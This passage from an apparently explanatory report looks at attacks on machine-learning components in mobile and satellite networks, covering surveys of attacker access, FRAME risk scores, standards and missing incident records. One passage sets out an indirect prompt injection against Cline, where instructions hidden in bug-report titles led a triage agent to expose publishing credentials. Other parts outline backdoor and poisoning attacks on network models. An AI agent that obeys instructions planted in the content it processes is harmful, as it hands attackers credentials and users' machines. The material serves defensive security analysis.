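| Channel estimation | Laboratory tests, with field trials planned | Deutsche Telekom |
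| Fully learned waveforms | Trade-show demonstration | Converge Digest's *DeepSig Showcases AI-Native Open RAN and Spectrum Intelligence Integrations* (2026) |
| AI agents for operations | Vendor's blueprint | Ericsson |

The studies of modulation classifiers and neural receivers described earlier therefore provide little direct evidence about the model that mobile networks use most. Link adaptation is closer to the learned controllers, because its decisions affect which blocks arrive and what information the base station gets about the channel as a result.

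### Recorded attacks

Every attack on a learned radio component described so far took place in a simulation, on recorded data, or on equipment that researchers controlled. In their announcements, the operators and vendors mention no attack on a learned component in a commercial network, but a company promoting new software has little reason to publicise one. Attackers have done serious damage to radio and industrial systems in other ways.

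In late April 2024, two Finnair flights to Tartu in Estonia turned back to Helsinki because of GPS interference, which Estonian officials blamed on Russia. Approaches to Tartu depended on GPS, so Finnair suspended the route for a month while the airport prepared an alternative.

Such interference works because GPS signals are very weak when they arrive. A GPS satellite is about 20,000 kilometres away and transmits the equivalent of roughly 500 watts towards the Earth. In free space, the signal from a 100-watt jammer 100 kilometres away would be about (100/500) × (20,000/100)² = 8,000 times as strong at the receiver. Receivers can pick a known code out of considerable interference, but many cannot cope with this much. Jamming requires no information about any model. The remedy at Tartu was a fallback that did not use GPS.

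A cyberattack in January 2024 cut off heating to more than 600 apartment buildings in Lviv, Ukraine, for almost two days in freezing weather. The security company Dragos, which named the malware FrostyGoop, found that it sent commands to heating controllers over Modbus, a common industrial protocol with no authentication. The controllers then gave inaccurate measurements and the system malfunctioned. The attackers benefited from old devices that accept any well-formed message, as in the water-plant experiments, and had no learned detector or controller to fool.

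Attacks on language models in public products are much better documented. In February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan described a flaw at Cline, which makes a coding assistant. Cline used a language-model agent to sort bug reports, and an outsider could hide instructions to the agent in a report's title. Because the agent could run commands, this gave the outsider a way to get the credentials that Cline used to publish its software.

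About a week later, someone used a stolen credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool that installed another AI agent on users' computers. Users downloaded it about 4,000 times in roughly eight hours. According to Khan, the attacker had exploited the same flaw. This was indirect prompt injection, which exploits the language model itself. The attack also left evidence in readable text and in a public software registry, which an attack on a base station would not do.

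### How much access attackers have

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) asked people who build AI systems which parts of those systems outsiders can access. Between April and July 2023, 271 practitioners answered at least part of the anonymous questionnaire. The researchers compared the answers with the assumptions behind published attacks and found that those assumptions often give attackers more access than they have in practice.

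A white-box evasion attack needs access to both the model and its inputs, which only 4.1% of participants gave outsiders. A black-box attack doesn't need access to the model, and 34.6% gave outsiders enough access for one. Only 6.6% reported that outsiders could access their training data, yet in a literature survey that Grosse and colleagues used for comparison, 13 of 16 poisoning studies altered 10% to 30% of the training data, and the other three altered more.

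The numbers of queries do not match either. The table compares what participants allow with what 11 black-box evasion attacks need.

| Queries by outsiders | Participants who allow this many | Attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

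The remaining 19.1% gave no answer. Between 24% and 29% of the systems would allow enough queries for an attack that needs 500, depending on where the 4.8% fall within their range.

The survey doesn't show that most systems are safe. Almost half the participants (48.1%) fine-tuned models from other organisations, which could already contain a backdoor. Many also collected training data from public sources that an attacker could alter beforehand. Grosse and colleagues found that all six kinds of attack they examined were possible against some participants' systems, and an earlier survey by Grosse reported real cases of poisoning and evasion.

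More than half the participants used inputs with only 10 to 1,000 features. With inputs this small, as with those of network controllers, a designed perturbation may have less advantage over noise than it has with images.

The sample leans towards Europe and North America, and the researchers don't list telecommunications among its main industries. The answers also cover only the access that practitioners know about. An engineer could truthfully say that a radio model accepts no outside queries, even though anyone nearby with a transmitter can affect its input.

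Attackers can query link adaptation models more easily than most radio models. A phone regularly reports how well it receives, and the base station tells it which modulation and coding to expect, so a modified phone can send a false report and see the result. With one report every 40 milliseconds, it could try 1,000 reports in 40 seconds. Slowing down their own phone would bring an attacker little benefit, but it would waste the cell's capacity, because a phone that receives 2 bits per symbol instead of 4 uses twice as much capacity for the same data. False reports could do the same to conventional link adaptation, and nobody has published a comparison of learned and conventional link adaptation under attack.

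Poisoning the model through false reports would take far more phones. Ericsson trained SoftBank's model on data from the actual network. If 10 million phones contributed equally to such a dataset, an attacker would need 100,000 of them to alter 1% of the data. Poisoning a model tuned to one small area could take far fewer.

### Two telecommunications systems that their owners assessed

Shapira and colleagues tested their risk-assessment tool, FRAME, on two telecommunications systems that companies had deployed, without attacking either one. Developers and researchers who worked on each system answered questions about it, and FRAME scored every kind of attack from 0 to 10 based on how feasible it is, how often similar attacks succeeded in published experiments, and how much harm it would do.

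The first system steers traffic in an Open RAN network by finding phones with unusually poor service and moving traffic to help them. The assumed attacker controls one phone or a group of infected phones and can send misleading traffic. FRAME scored a backdoor attack highest, at 7.0. The attacker would send normal-looking traffic that contains a hidden trigger, wait for the operator to retrain the model on it, and later use the trigger to get priority. Poisoning that makes the model worse overall scored 6.4, and two evasion attacks scored about 5.5.

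The second system runs on a satellite and uses beam hopping, repeatedly choosing which areas on the ground to serve based on demand. The attacker again controls infected devices but can't choose where they are. An evasion attack scored highest, at 7.4. The devices would try different traffic patterns, observe which ones led to poor beam choices, and refine those. Poisoning scored 6.4, and attacks that slow the model down with inputs that take long to process scored about 6.

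The owners agreed with both rankings, and three experts in adversarial machine learning gave each the maximum score of 10 for accuracy. But Shapira and colleagues showed the owners and the experts FRAME's answers before asking for their opinions, which makes agreement more likely. Having them rank the attacks first would have been a stricter test. The experts also proposed a new question about how many queries an attack needs, because an operator's monitoring might notice an attack that needs many. This concern applies particularly to the attack ranked first for the satellite.

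Some of these attacks may not depend on machine learning. When thousands of infected devices request service in one area, they create real demand, and any scheduler that follows demand would send a beam there. An attack would show a weakness in the model only if it did more harm than the same amount of ordinary extra traffic, much as a computed perturbation has to do more harm than noise of the same size.

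The high score for a backdoor seems to conflict with the survey, in which only 4.7% of participants gave outsiders access to both training data and inputs. The traffic-steering system may be an exception, since phones supply its inputs and also supply its training data if the operator retrains on live traffic. In that case, the risk depends largely on how the operator checks data before retraining. Ericsson advertises "continuous learning software" in its subscription but doesn't explain in the announcement how it screens the data.

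### Standards and official guidance

Current guidance includes attacks on learned models but is mostly about how organisations manage data, access and development. NIST's voluntary taxonomy defines the attacks and reviews defences. Shapira and colleagues point out that NIST's guidelines leave system owners to decide which risks to tackle first.

The European standards body ETSI published baseline security requirements for AI systems in 2025 and turned them into a European Standard in 2026. The requirements cover the whole life of a system, from analyzing threats and protecting training data to monitoring and disposal. They apply to AI in general and contain no test for radio signals.

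The O-RAN Alliance, which develops the Open RAN interfaces for mobile networks, includes poisoned training data and altered models in its threat analysis. 3GPP, which writes the technical standards for 5G, specifies which network functions may share trained models and take part in joint training. These access rules make it harder for an intruder to replace a model, but they can't stop an outsider from transmitting or a legitimate phone from sending false reports.

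3GPP already has tests that could be adapted. In one, a 5G base station must keep at least 95% of its maximum throughput while a specified interfering signal is present. This signal is ordinary interference that isn't designed against the receiver. A test laboratory could replace it with a computed perturbation of the same power and measure the difference in throughput. This would also provide the comparison with noise that several of the radio experiments lacked.

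6G standards could include such a test from the start. *Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks* reports that 3GPP and the International Telecommunication Union are still discussing 6G security. The IEEE Focus Group on Physical Layer Security, whose white paper is advice and not a standard, expects AI to create more ways to attack 6G networks.

Laws are also general. Grosse and colleagues note that Article 15 of the EU's AI Act names poisoning and evasion but requires measures against them only "where appropriate". They consider this wording crucial because access differs so much between systems.

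### Why a lack of recorded incidents proves little

The absence of incident reports is strong evidence only if people would probably notice and publish an attack. Suppose attackers have targeted learned radio components 20 times. If each attack had a 50% chance of becoming public, the chance of no public record would be about one in a million. If each had a 2% chance, it would be 0.98²⁰, or 67%. Nobody knows the true rate, but there are good reasons to think it is low.

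Attackers also had few targets until recently. Ericsson's first features went on sale only in the second quarter of 2026, and neural receivers still have no reported commercial use. Grosse and colleagues similarly suggest that the small share of vulnerable systems in their survey may partly explain why people have found few incidents. This explanation weakens for link adaptation as operators install it more widely.

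Reporting rules are designed for outages. In the United States, mobile operators must report outages that last at least 30 minutes and affect at least 900,000 user-minutes, equivalent to 30,000 users for half an hour. The regulator treats these reports as confidential. An attack that halves data speeds in one cell for an afternoon would not count as an outage, and the operator could keep it private.

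An operator might not recognise an attack, because data speeds also fall when a cell is crowded, when rain weakens some high-frequency links, or when a neighbour's equipment develops a fault. If an attack cancelled the 10% average gain from learned link adaptation at one site, engineers could easily conclude that the software worked less well there.

Investigators would need the model's exact input to prove that someone had computed a signal to mislead it, and operators have little reason to keep that input. A 5G channel 100 MHz wide typically produces about 123 million complex samples a second. At four bytes per sample, one antenna produces almost 1.8 terabytes an hour, and a base station may have 64 antennas. An operator could save short recordings when throughput drops unexpectedly, but these might miss the signal, because a learned controller may still be making poor decisions after the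 signal that misled it has ended.
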